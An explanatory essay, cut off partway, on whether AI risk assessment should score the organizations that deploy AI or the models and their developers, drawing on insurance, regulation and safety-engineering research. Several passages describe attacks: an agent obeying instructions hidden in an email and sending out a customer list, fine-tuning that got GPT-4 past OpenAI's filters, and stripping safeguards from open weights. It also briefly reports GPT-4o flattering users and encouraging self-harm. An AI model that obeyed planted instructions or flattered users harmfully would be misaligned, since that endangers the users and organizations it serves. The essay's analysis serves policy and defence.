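# Scoring the organizations that deploy AI for risk, rather than the models they use

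## What a deployer is and what can be scored

Deployer risk scoring means rating organizations on how safely they use artificial intelligence. An assessor looks at who in the organization can change what the AI has access to, who monitors its output, how well the staff understand it and what has gone wrong before. Most AI safety testing instead examines the model, the trained program that takes in text or images and produces answers, code or decisions. Testers measure how often a model makes mistakes and how easily a user can get it to do something harmful. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) repeats the criticism that auditors who concentrate on a model's outputs fail to understand how it works inside an organization.

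An insurer deciding whether to cover a company's use of AI, or a regulator with few inspectors, must choose what to examine. Specialists disagree about whether to examine the organization as well as the model or instead of it. Some of the disagreement arises because writers use "deployer" for different companies in the same supply chain.

### From the developer to the business that uses the product

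When a law firm uses a language model to read contracts, three organizations may be involved. The developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and supplies it to others. A software firm pays for access to the model, writes standing instructions for it, connects it to a database of case law and sells the result to lawyers. This makes it a downstream developer, an organization that modifies another's model, for instance by further training or by adding tools. The law firm is a deployer, an organization that puts someone else's model to work in a product or in its own operations. It buys the product, decides which staff may use it and on whose files, and may have someone check the output.

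*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) names real companies in each position. It lists Harvey, which makes legal software, among the downstream developers, and the law firm Orrick and the bank JP Morgan Chase among the deployers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and certification, and many of the co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

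One company can hold two of these positions. The software firm in the example is both a deployer and a downstream developer, because it has put someone else's model into a product. The law firm would also become a downstream developer if it fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of its own documents. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, makes this point about deployers in general.

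The law firm's staff work with an AI system, which consists of the model and its instructions, data, tools, permissions and safeguards. The developer supplies the model and some safeguards, the software firm adds instructions and tools, and the law firm adds its own files and decides what the system may open. An AI system that plans and takes actions with little or no human review is called an agent.

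A model can change substantially between its original developer and its final use. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets accidentally weakened a model's safety training. It also cites work on low-cost ways to improve a finished model. Most of these techniques raised test performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and the fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. Many organizations can make such changes. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models, which allows modification, grew from over 1,000 customer organizations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

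Williams and colleagues leave out businesses that use a model as it comes, as does *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies. Its definition of a developer is broad enough to include a firm that significantly extends a model's abilities by adding tools, so it might cover the software firm, but it would not cover the law firm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) instead uses "deployer" for the organization that adapts the model for a particular purpose. Several such organizations may work on one product, in sequence or in parallel, and none of them fully understands how it works. The developer cannot see that the law firm's partners skim a summary before signing it, and the law firm has no way to inspect the model's training.

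The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), defines these roles differently again. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system "under its authority", and a provider is whoever develops one and markets it under its own name.

### Four things to rate

In the contract-reading example, an assessor could rate the model, the AI system as installed at the law firm, the law firm itself, or the company that trained the model. Standards bodies have long accepted that any of these can be assessed. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, allows an assessor to examine a product, process, system, person or organization, or a combination of them.

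A model score is a rating based on tests of the model itself. Some tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that allow comparison between models. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Trout and colleagues call benchmarks blunt instruments, good for spotting trends but less good for pricing a particular use.

Testers can run similar exercises on the whole AI system, and the results may be quite different. Trout and colleagues hold that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their safeguards, their instructions, how they retrieve documents and where they run. This is why the words "model" and "system" should be kept apart. A model that refuses to disclose private data in a laboratory test may still leak such data once a software firm connects the model to a client database and an email account.

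A deployer score is a rating of an organization based on its controls, practices, staff and record in using AI. The evidence includes logs of past incidents, plans for handling future ones, and how often human reviewers overrule the AI. To assess staff, Trout and colleagues suggest asking who in the company is responsible for AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether they can explain the safeguards on the company's own AI agents.

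One example is the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three permissions: to process material from untrusted sources, to see non-public data, and to communicate externally or make significant changes internally. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, obey instructions hidden in it and send out a customer list. Checking whether an agent complies with the rule assesses the AI system, while checking whether anyone at the firm knows the rule and has the authority to enforce it assesses the deployer. The two kinds of evidence overlap a good deal in practice, since somebody in the organization set the agent's permissions.

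Ratings of AI developers cover matters that no test of their models would reveal, such as how well they guard the models against theft, how they use them internally and who can stop a release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at all of this. They use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from examining one part, such as a model in isolation, as though it were enough to judge the risk of the whole. They apply the term to AI developers, but the definition also fits deployers. An assessor who inspected a law firm's policies without testing its software would be making the same error.

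Researchers in this field were late to study the organizations that use AI. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) proposed three layers of audit: governance audits of the companies that design and distribute models, audits of the models before release, and audits of the applications built on them. The results of each layer would inform the others. They proposed no separate layer for businesses that buy the applications.

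Smaller units than these are possible. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that nobody can insure a general-purpose agent as such, because it may do anything from drafting a letter to deleting a database, and the possible losses are not comparable. It proposes using a single episode as the unit, made up of one customer, one task and the trace, which is the log of what the agent did. An insurer could then estimate losses from episodes of the same kind.

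### Scores, audits and certificates

A score, an audit and a certificate are different things, though one assessment can produce all three.

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering information about an object and evaluating it objectively to find out how far the object meets specified requirements. Somebody has to set those requirements before the audit starts. Writers on AI use the word differently. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for a check on results, mostly after release, and use "assurance" for a broader review that also covers how people built and ran the system. Brundage and colleagues include an organization's activities and records in what an audit covers.

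A certificate is a statement that the object has met the requirements. *Conformity assessment*, a plain-language guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes certification as written assurance from an independent body. If the law firm inspected itself and reported that it met the requirements, ISO/IEC would call the report a declaration. If a bank sent the firm a questionnaire before hiring it, that would be a second-party check, because the bank has an interest as a customer. Only a third party with no such interest and no tie to the firm can certify it. The certificate has a stated scope and carries no legal guarantee of its own, and the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it.

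A score places things on a scale so that readers can compare them. Trout and colleagues offer a well-established example from fire insurance as a precedent. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their emergency communications, fire departments and water supply, and property insurers charge less where the score is better. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar composite score for AI agents. It would combine the state of an agent's safeguards and monitoring, its performance under stress tests and the quality of the organization's governance, so it would rate both the AI system and its deployer.

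Many of the scores given to organizations are maturity models, which grade how developed an organization's practices are. Maturity models can also be applied to AI systems. Kim and colleagues built a matrix for grading a system practice by practice, from the first decision to build it to monitoring it in use. They tried the matrix on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the matrix. The trials revealed problems specific to each system, but were not designed to show that a higher grade leads to less harm. Kim and colleagues treat the link between good process and good results as a widely accepted premise.

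In practice, a score conveys more detail than a certificate. A certificate shows that its holder met a standard, but not by how much. It also doesn't show how much is at stake. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that makes trades for a brokerage with one that summarizes internal documents for a law firm. Even if the model and safeguards were identical, an insurer would expect very different claims.

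### Two firms with the same model

In a hypothetical example, two firms use the same model, which makes an error once in every 1,000 tasks. Each year, each firm gives it 100,000 tasks and can expect 100 errors.

Firm A has the model summarize documents. Its staff catch 95% of the errors, and each missed error costs $100. Firm B lets the model issue refunds to customers. Its staff catch 40% of the errors, and each missed error costs $2,000. A firm's expected yearly loss is the number of tasks per year, times the error rate, times the share of errors that staff miss, times the cost of a missed error.

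| Case | Errors a year | Missed errors | Cost of each | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 100 | 5 | $100 | $500 |
| Firm B | 100 | 60 | $2,000 | $120,000 |
| Firm B, if the model erred half as often | 50 | 30 | $2,000 | $60,000 |
| Firm B, if staff caught 90% of errors | 100 | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

Firm B loses 240 times as much as Firm A with an identical model. Its weaker checking accounts for a factor of 12, and the work it gives the model accounts for a factor of 20. If Firm B checked as well as Firm A, it would still lose $10,000 a year, 20 times as much as Firm A. A deployer score that covered only the quality of a firm's controls would leave out this difference.

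Halving the model's error rate saves Firm B $60,000 a year but saves Firm A only $250. Raising Firm B's catch rate to 90% saves it $100,000. Better checking saves Firm B more because its checking has so much room to improve. The share of errors it misses falls to a sixth of its current level, while the error rate only halves. If Firm B already caught 90% of errors, halving the error rate or halving the missed share would each save it $10,000.

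Because the factors multiply, neither a model score nor a deployer score is enough to determine the risk. Suppose Firm B raised its catch rate to 90% but switched to a cheaper model that made an error in one of every 100 tasks. Its deployer score would improve, but its annual loss would rise from $120,000 to $200,000.

The arithmetic has the same form as the core of the pricing formula in Trout and colleagues, where expected loss is severity times probability times exposure. The arithmetic simplifies reality in at least two ways. It treats the catch rate as independent of the model, though reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. It also uses averages, which leaves out the risk that a single error ruins a firm or that one fault affects many firms at once.

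People who work on AI risk have taken three positions on what to rate. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, puts the deployer first. It told NTIA that regulators should focus on the operators of algorithms rather than their developers. Brundage and colleagues start with the model and its developer, and consider an audit of a downstream company fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it builds on. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a tradition of safety engineering in which assessors judge each system in the setting where it runs.

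## The case for scoring deployers

The case for scoring deployers begins with the claim that nobody can tell from a model alone whether it will cause harm. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*. They object to the common practice of testing and retraining models in the hope of making misuse impossible, which they compare to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

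### The email and the attachment

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or file. Suppose the attacker asks a model for an email telling an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are in the attachment. The text contains nothing malicious, and a manager might ask for the same email. The harm is in the attachment, which the attacker adds later and the model never sees. The model therefore lacks the information it needs to tell the attacker from the manager, and training cannot supply it. A developer who wanted to rule out phishing would have to make the model refuse to write emails, which would also stop ordinary uses such as marketing.

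The attacker in the example doesn't need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, because the request breaks no rule that the model could enforce. Developers may eventually fix jailbreaks, but that wouldn't solve this problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern elsewhere. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. Somebody trying to grow a pathogen would mostly ask general questions about biology, so ensuring that a model never helped would mean making it refuse all bioengineering questions. They also wrote that the dangerous information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part. That part of the essay is now dated. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors,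 models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse. A model still can't tell what a user will do with its answer, but misjudging this may now do more harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant a few exceptions in the essay. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorized. They also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to make its model refuse all nudes, which gives up much less than refusing all emails. By that reasoning, a developer can prevent harm without knowing the context when little is lost by blocking the innocent uses. The legal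 researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied that safety is sometimes a model property.

The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also applies to accidents and biased output, though less strongly. They exclude harm from relying on a model's faulty legal or medical advice, where they say studying models makes sense. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to score ordinary businesses. A law firm whose partners skim a faulty summary has not misused the model, but an insurer would probably see more claims of that kind than claims about customers who turned out to be phishing.

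### The missing step

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses against misuse to sit outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. Mail providers and the victim's employer run those defenses. The model's deployer in this case is the attacker, who is unlikely to volunteer for an assessment. They show that the model lacks the information needed to judge whether a use is safe, but not that the deployer has that information and will act on it.

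A case for deployer scores needs three more claims:

- The deployer knows things about the use that the developer does not, and can act on them.
- Deployers differ enough in how well they do this to be worth telling apart.
- An outside assessor can see the difference before anything goes wrong.

The claim about knowledge is plausible for an honest business. A company that sends marketing emails through an agent knows who is on the mailing list and where the links lead, and it can have an employee approve each campaign. Evidence that deployers differ enough, and that an assessor could detect the differences, would have to come from incident records and loss data. Narayanan and Kapoor offer neither, since they were not arguing for a score.

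They come closest to proposing a duty on deployers near the end, where they suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They cite the principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. A host can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveal far more about a user's intentions than any single request does. The host may be the developer, a cloud company or a business running the model on its own computers. An assessor could check whether a host does this monitoring and count the result as one part of a deployer score.

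### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues reach a similar view from safety engineering. They call work on general-purpose models "upstream" safety. Researchers doing this work examine, for example, whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, without reference to any particular application. McDermid and colleagues call the traditional practice of judging a system in its setting "downstream" safety.

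Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply and concentrate on the quality of its control software. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

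A test of the robot can show that the switch works, but someone at the factory has to use it every time, even when production is behind schedule. To find out whether they do, an assessor would have to look at the factory's procedures, training and management. McDermid and colleagues do not go this far. The organization is only one part of the setting they consider, and they describe upstream safety as "a river in its own right".

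McDermid and colleagues also explain why engineers can't test a component for every possible use in advance. One of the group advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, fit one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analyzing all the possible arrangements was harder than analyzing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. The acceptable failure rate also varies with the use. Tests of language models may find that jailbreaks succeed tens of percent of the time, while safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations. McDermid and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether the higher rate is tolerable without knowing what the system is for.

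Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, uses a similar idea to criticize leading developers' published safety frameworks. These documents set thresholds for what a model can do and commit the developer to safeguards once a model crosses one. Singhal calls this security, meaning the enforcement of rules that the developer wrote. The international standard that Singhal cites defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and society decides what is tolerable. A locked gun is secure, but whether a country is safe from guns depends on its laws and its gun owners' training and habits. Singhal writes that current practice "makes the model secure, not the system safe". However, Singhal does not single out deployers, and also traces responsibility to the people who produced the training data, ranked the model's answers and wrote its guiding principles.

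Advocates can cite studies of past disasters as evidence that organizations cause accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases from Chernobyl to the Challenger space shuttle and finds the same habits recurring, such as constant rushing, rewards for growth over caution and reluctance to hear bad news. One case is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test using an ordinary financial model. The test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and the department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and depositors started the run that destroyed it. The original model was right about the risk, so a test of its accuracy would have missed the problem.

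Many of Kroll and colleagues' other cases involve organizations that design and build things, such as NASA and Boeing, so the lesson applies to AI developers at least as much as to deployers. They also warn against shifting responsibility onto whoever operates a machine. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car failed to recognize a cyclist and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. People who watch over automation tend to lose concentration, and Kroll and colleagues consider them generally ineffective as a backup. A deployer score that awarded points for having a human reviewer might therefore reward an arrangement whose main effect is to give the organization someone to blame.

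### Capacity and incentives

*Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) applies the argument to the institutions that use AI. Terren, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, objects that the EU's AI Act gives deployers mostly procedural duties, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight. A company could comply with both while giving its reviewers thirty seconds per decision and paying their manager by the number of decisions processed. The duties don't test whether the company can use the system well or has any reason to.

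Terren compares a multinational that has its own lawyers and audit procedures with a small recruitment platform that buys an off-the-shelf AI tool and can barely supervise it. The Act puts both in the same risk class. Terren would look at four features of the setting:

- whether the institution's incentives favor the public or a short-term goal such as cutting costs
- whether it has the staff, technology and legal safeguards to notice and handle harm
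- whether somebody is clearly responsible and the people affected can challenge a decision
- whether oversight continues after launch and adapts to new problems

An assessor could turn much of this list into a deployer score, but not all of it. A job applicant's legal right to contest a rejection depends on the country, and it would be odd to give a company a worse score because the law there doesn't grant that right. The same deployer can also have some features that lower its risk and others that raise it. The multinational has more capacity than the small platform, but it may also have stronger reasons to cut staff and automate quickly.

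Terren's two main examples are weaker than the comparison. One is social media recommendation software that promotes polarizing material because the platform profits from attention. Large platforms generally build this software themselves, so the same company is both developer and deployer. The other is a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges. Terren blames a lack of proper oversight in using the tool, but the tool had learned the bias from past hiring decisions, and its developer might have found it by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the college. Both cases show harm from software that met its technical standards, but neither shows that assessing the deployer would have caught something that better software testing would have missed.

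An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, recommends that deployers assess the risks of their particular uses and leave society-wide risks to others. The essay questions whether companies should do this alone. Drawing on research into corporate compliance, it argues that firms tend to reinterpret new duties to fit existing routines, and so filter out the information about risk that a regulator wanted. It proposes bringing in outside experts and giving small businesses and public bodies shared resources for some of the work. If this is right, a score based on a questionnaire that the deployer fills in alone would be worth little.

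### Airlines, hospitals and other operators

Other industries already place safety duties on the businesses that use dangerous products. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* (2026), an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner at a software company, collects nine examples and uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety work ends where a product is made. Boeing and Airbus build aircraft, but airlines, air traffic services and maintenance firms must each run a staffed safety-management system. Hospitals help track the harm that medical devices cause after sale, because the manufacturer doesn't see the patients. Cloud companies secure their own infrastructure and leave customers to secure what they put on it. Under US guidance, banks must manage the risks of the models they use.

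The author overstates the case in concluding that every mature industry has given the same answer. In an earlier version, *The factory gate fallacy*, the author thanks the AI model Claude for help in extending the comparison from cybersecurity to eight other fields. Some of these fit poorly. The car standard binds suppliers and the companies that assemble their parts, and the food standard binds processors. Those firms resemble developers and downstream developers more than they resemble a business that buys a finished product. Aviation, medical devices and banking are better matches.

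The essay argues that somebody at each deployer should be responsible for AI safety, with more people and more independence as the stakes rise. It does not propose a score. A system that affects fewer than 1,000 people a week would need one part-time owner with the authority to stop it. Above a million people, the owner, the person who validates the system and the auditor should all be separate. Scoring does have a precedent in aviation, where researchers have worked on ways to measure how mature an operator's safety management is.

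But airlines fly aircraft that a regulator has already certified. McDermid and colleagues write that in many sectors, independent reviewers examine the evidence that a product is safe before a regulator approves it, and that this has worked well in aerospace and healthcare. The operator's duties are in addition to this review. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) overlooks this. It argues that safety work on models "will always fail" and proposes requiring official approval for deployments instead, but the precedents it lists, airworthiness certificates and the approval of medical products, are checks on the product.

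The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the product check is weak. As Kroll and colleagues recount, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody explained the differences to pilots. Fatal crashes followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. Even an airline with excellent training could not have prepared pilots for differences it didn't know about. The case also supports downstream assessment, since Boeing had relied on evidence from a different aircraft.

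According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while AI systems keep changing. A supplier may update its model after another business has built a product on it. A certificate for an AI product would therefore go out of date sooner than one for aircraft software, and somebody would have to keep checking the system in use. The deployer is well placed to do that, although it may not know what the supplier changed.

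The analogy is thus a reason to add checks on operators, but not to drop checks on products. *Don't just aim for frontier labs* accepts that the gravest risks still call for checks on the models themselves. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, the businesses using it could not make up for missing safeguards at the developer, however skilled they were.

### When the developer cannot intervene

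Deployers matter more when the developer has given up control of the model, as with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because it cannot recall the copies.

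*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the number of requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that open weights give a business control over its data and over when the model changes, but also make it responsible for deployment and maintenance.

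If the law firm downloaded a model to keep client files on its own servers, nobody else would watch for misuse or install corrections. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer's fix for an open-weight model works only if the organizations using the model adopt the fix. An assessor could check how quickly the firm installs fixes, whether it keeps logs and whether it tests the model again after fine-tuning. At a business like this, the deployer is the main party that can still reduce the risk of accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the best open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

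Scoring deployers does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a criminal can download the same weights and will never apply for insurance or answer a bank's questionnaire. Tse and colleagues add that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with no technical ability. They agree that an open release moves oversight downstream, but conclude that developers must concentrate on precautions that take effect before release or survive it. These include removing dangerous material from the training data and testing what a well-resourced group could make the model do after tampering with it. Some of the co-authors work for Z.AI, which makes open-weight models and has a commercial interest in releasing them, so their emphasis on developers' duties is somewhat more credible.

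Developers can also choose who receives a model first. Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While access is restricted, a developer can assess each organization before letting it use the model, but it can't refuse anyone once the weights are public.

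## The case for scoring models and their developers

Far fewer organizations develop AI models than deploy them, so a regulator can examine each developer more closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten companies in the United States that build the most advanced systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Downstream developers, which modify existing models, appear to number in the thousands, according to Williams and colleagues. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosts more than 900,000, many of which seem to be modified copies of others. Businesses that use models without modifying them must outnumber downstream developers.

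Developers tend to have the money and expertise to fix what an assessor finds. If a developer fixes a model on its own servers, the fix can reach every customer who uses the model there. A deployer that uses the model over the internet can't examine the model's training or internal workings, so the deployer may miss a fault or be unable to fix one.

These arguments show that inspection is easy and repairs are possible at the developer, but not that most losses arise there. In the earlier example, an inspector at the developer would not have seen the difference between Firm A and Firm B.

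A stronger argument for scoring models is that some have dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. If thousands of businesses had such a model, one careless or malicious business could do great damage even if the average deployer score were high. Discovering this ability also required testing the model, because inspecting businesses would not have revealed it.

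### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. O'Keefe thinks some precautions make sense in the model itself, while others belong in the AI system or the setting where it runs. In O'Keefe's view, choosing the right place takes skill, and blanket statements that rule out either kind are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed a few exceptions to their claim, so the two sides disagree mainly about how many there are.

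Hacking is a difficult case for both approaches. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about phishing emails. But hacking could do much more harm than one more phishing email, and refusing all such requests would deprive defenders of a tool they badly want.

Anthropic dealt with this in June 2026 by offering closely related models on different terms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that the public got Claude Fable 5, whose protections pass some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, while selected organizations got Claude Mythos 5. An Anthropic product manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the protections would also turn away some legitimate security work. Anthropic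 thus accepted that it would block some innocent uses by the public. It then asked some customers who they were so that it could lift the restrictions for them, which is one way to get the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks.

This arrangement also shows the difference between scoring a model and scoring its developer. Anthropic can adjust its protections for one customer and leave them in place for another. An assessor who tested Fable 5 with the protections off would learn what the model can do, but not what the public can get it to do, which depends on how well Anthropic designs and runs the protections.

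### Companies that modify models

An assessor learns less from tests of the original model once another company has changed it. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford examine what lawmakers in the EU and the UK could do about this. They assume lawmakers will regulate the original developers in any case, so the open question is whether to regulate downstream developers as well.

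A downstream developer can raise the risk by weakening a model's safeguards or increasing its abilities. The developer may weaken the safeguards by accident, as in the experiments with harmless training data described earlier, but can also do so deliberately and in ways that are hard to notice. In one experiment that Williams and colleagues cite, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions. They got past the company's inspection of the training data and its filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

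A company can increase a model's abilities by teaching it to use a search engine, having a second model choose the best of several answers, or adding scaffolding, which is software that organizes the model's work so that it can act as an agent. Even a legitimate improvement can help an attacker. For example, if a security firm makes a model better at finding flaws, anyone who uses that model can find them more easily.

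Williams and colleagues say verifiable examples of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, perhaps because it is difficult to prove that the modification caused a particular harm. They think it plausible that people used modified image models to make some of the fake pornographic pictures reported in the press, but they don't know. Their case therefore depends on experiments that show what is possible.

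They set out three options for lawmakers, which could be combined.

| Option | What it would involve | Main benefit | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers | Registration, record-keeping, tests and incident reports by companies that modify models | A regulator could act directly against a dangerous modification | Heavy burdens on start-ups, many more companies to police, and duties that some could not fulfill without better access to the model |
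| Make the original developers guard against modification | Testing likely changes, monitoring and vetting customers, limiting fine-tuning | Few companies to regulate, and many already do some of this | No direct power over the company that made the change, a risk of excessive restriction and surveillance, and little effect on open-weight models |
| Add no new rules | Clarifying who must pay compensation for harm, or publishing voluntary guidance | No expansion of regulation | Weak incentives, and difficulty for victims in proving who was at fault |

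A regulator might ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If thousands of companies had to produce one, there might not be enough qualified people to write them or enough officials to read them properly. Scoring deployers carefully would run into the same shortage of experts, because there are many more deployers than developers to assess.

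The second option has a loophole, because a developer barred from training on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do the training afterwards. Lawmakers might close this loophole by holding the parent company responsible. The option could also push developers to forbid modifications, or to store customers' conversations for long periods to prove they were monitoring them. Under the third option, compensation law can cover harms that nobody thought to write a rule about, but it applies only after the harm, and courts change it slowly.

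Williams and colleagues recommend at least voluntary guidance. They expect that rules requiring the original developers to limit the risks of modification will be necessary. Rules for downstream developers may also be justified where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

They sketch a test for deciding which companies such rules would cover. The original model must be regulated. The company must also either have knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or have another reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. A company that met the test would have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had added enough protection to compensate.

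Almost everything in this test concerns the model and the change. Williams and colleagues considered selecting companies by revenue or number of employees, but judged that size, though easy to measure, is a poor indicator of risk. A small company can strip out safeguards cheaply. They draw a parallel with aviation, where anyone who modifies a certified aircraft, for example by fitting new wingtips, must get a further certificate showing that the altered aircraft is still safe. The certificate doesn't rate the company that made the change.

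Williams and colleagues leave out businesses that use a model without modifying it, so their conclusion isn't evidence against scoring the law firm in the earlier example. Their worry about regulating large numbers of small organizations applies even more strongly to such businesses. But their main reason for regulating downstream developers is that these developers can undo the original developer's safeguards. That reason doesn't apply to a firm that doesn't modify the model, so a case for assessing the firm has to rest on how it uses the model.

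### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the law to focus on developers, but they object to defining its scope by the properties of the developers' models. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the US Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million. The threshold was a rough way to identify the next generation of models. In the same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by using more computation on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

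Even measuring the computation is difficult. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and a law would have to say whether that computation counts and how to treat training runs that fail and restart from an earlier point. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that different states would answer such questions differently, and that developers would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, though they don't think the questions are unanswerable.

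They also criticize rules on how people use AI, which can be at least as burdensome as rules on models. Such rules fall first on the businesses that adopt AI, and the cost of compliance may discourage adoption. This objection to compulsory assessment of deployers has less force against a voluntary score that earns a business cheaper insurance, because the business could ignore the score if it cost more than it saved.

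Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. The requirements would cover what the company does as well as what its models can do. An inspector might ask how the company protects secret training methods, or whether it would notice an employee sabotaging a safety system. They also argue that if a model develops dangerous tendencies, it will probably do so during training, when there is not yet a deployer to inspect.

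American law already regulates companies as a whole in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules for AI should be. They leave aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and accept that rules on models and uses still have a role.

Their proposal shows that one can favor judging organizations without wanting to score deployers. The argument that products change too fast for product-by-product rules also applies to a business that switches models every few months. The spending threshold would not work for deployers, because it relies on there being only a few very expensive projects. A law firm's AI budget is a poor indicator of whether its partners check AI-generated summaries. The threshold would also miss a small company that removed the safeguards from someone else's expensive model,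 which is the case Williams and colleagues' test is meant to catch.

### How developers vet their customers

A developer may itself have to judge deployers to control a dangerous model. Williams and colleagues include such checks among the duties lawmakers could place on developers, and cite a precedent in the chemical industry. Under EU law, companies that sell certain chemicals that can be used in bombs, such as ammonium nitrate, must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases.

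Early checks on AI customers were simple. In 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organizations that used its models through its API. An analyst named Litan told IT Brew (2025) that the check relied on identity documents and verified the organization, not each of its users.

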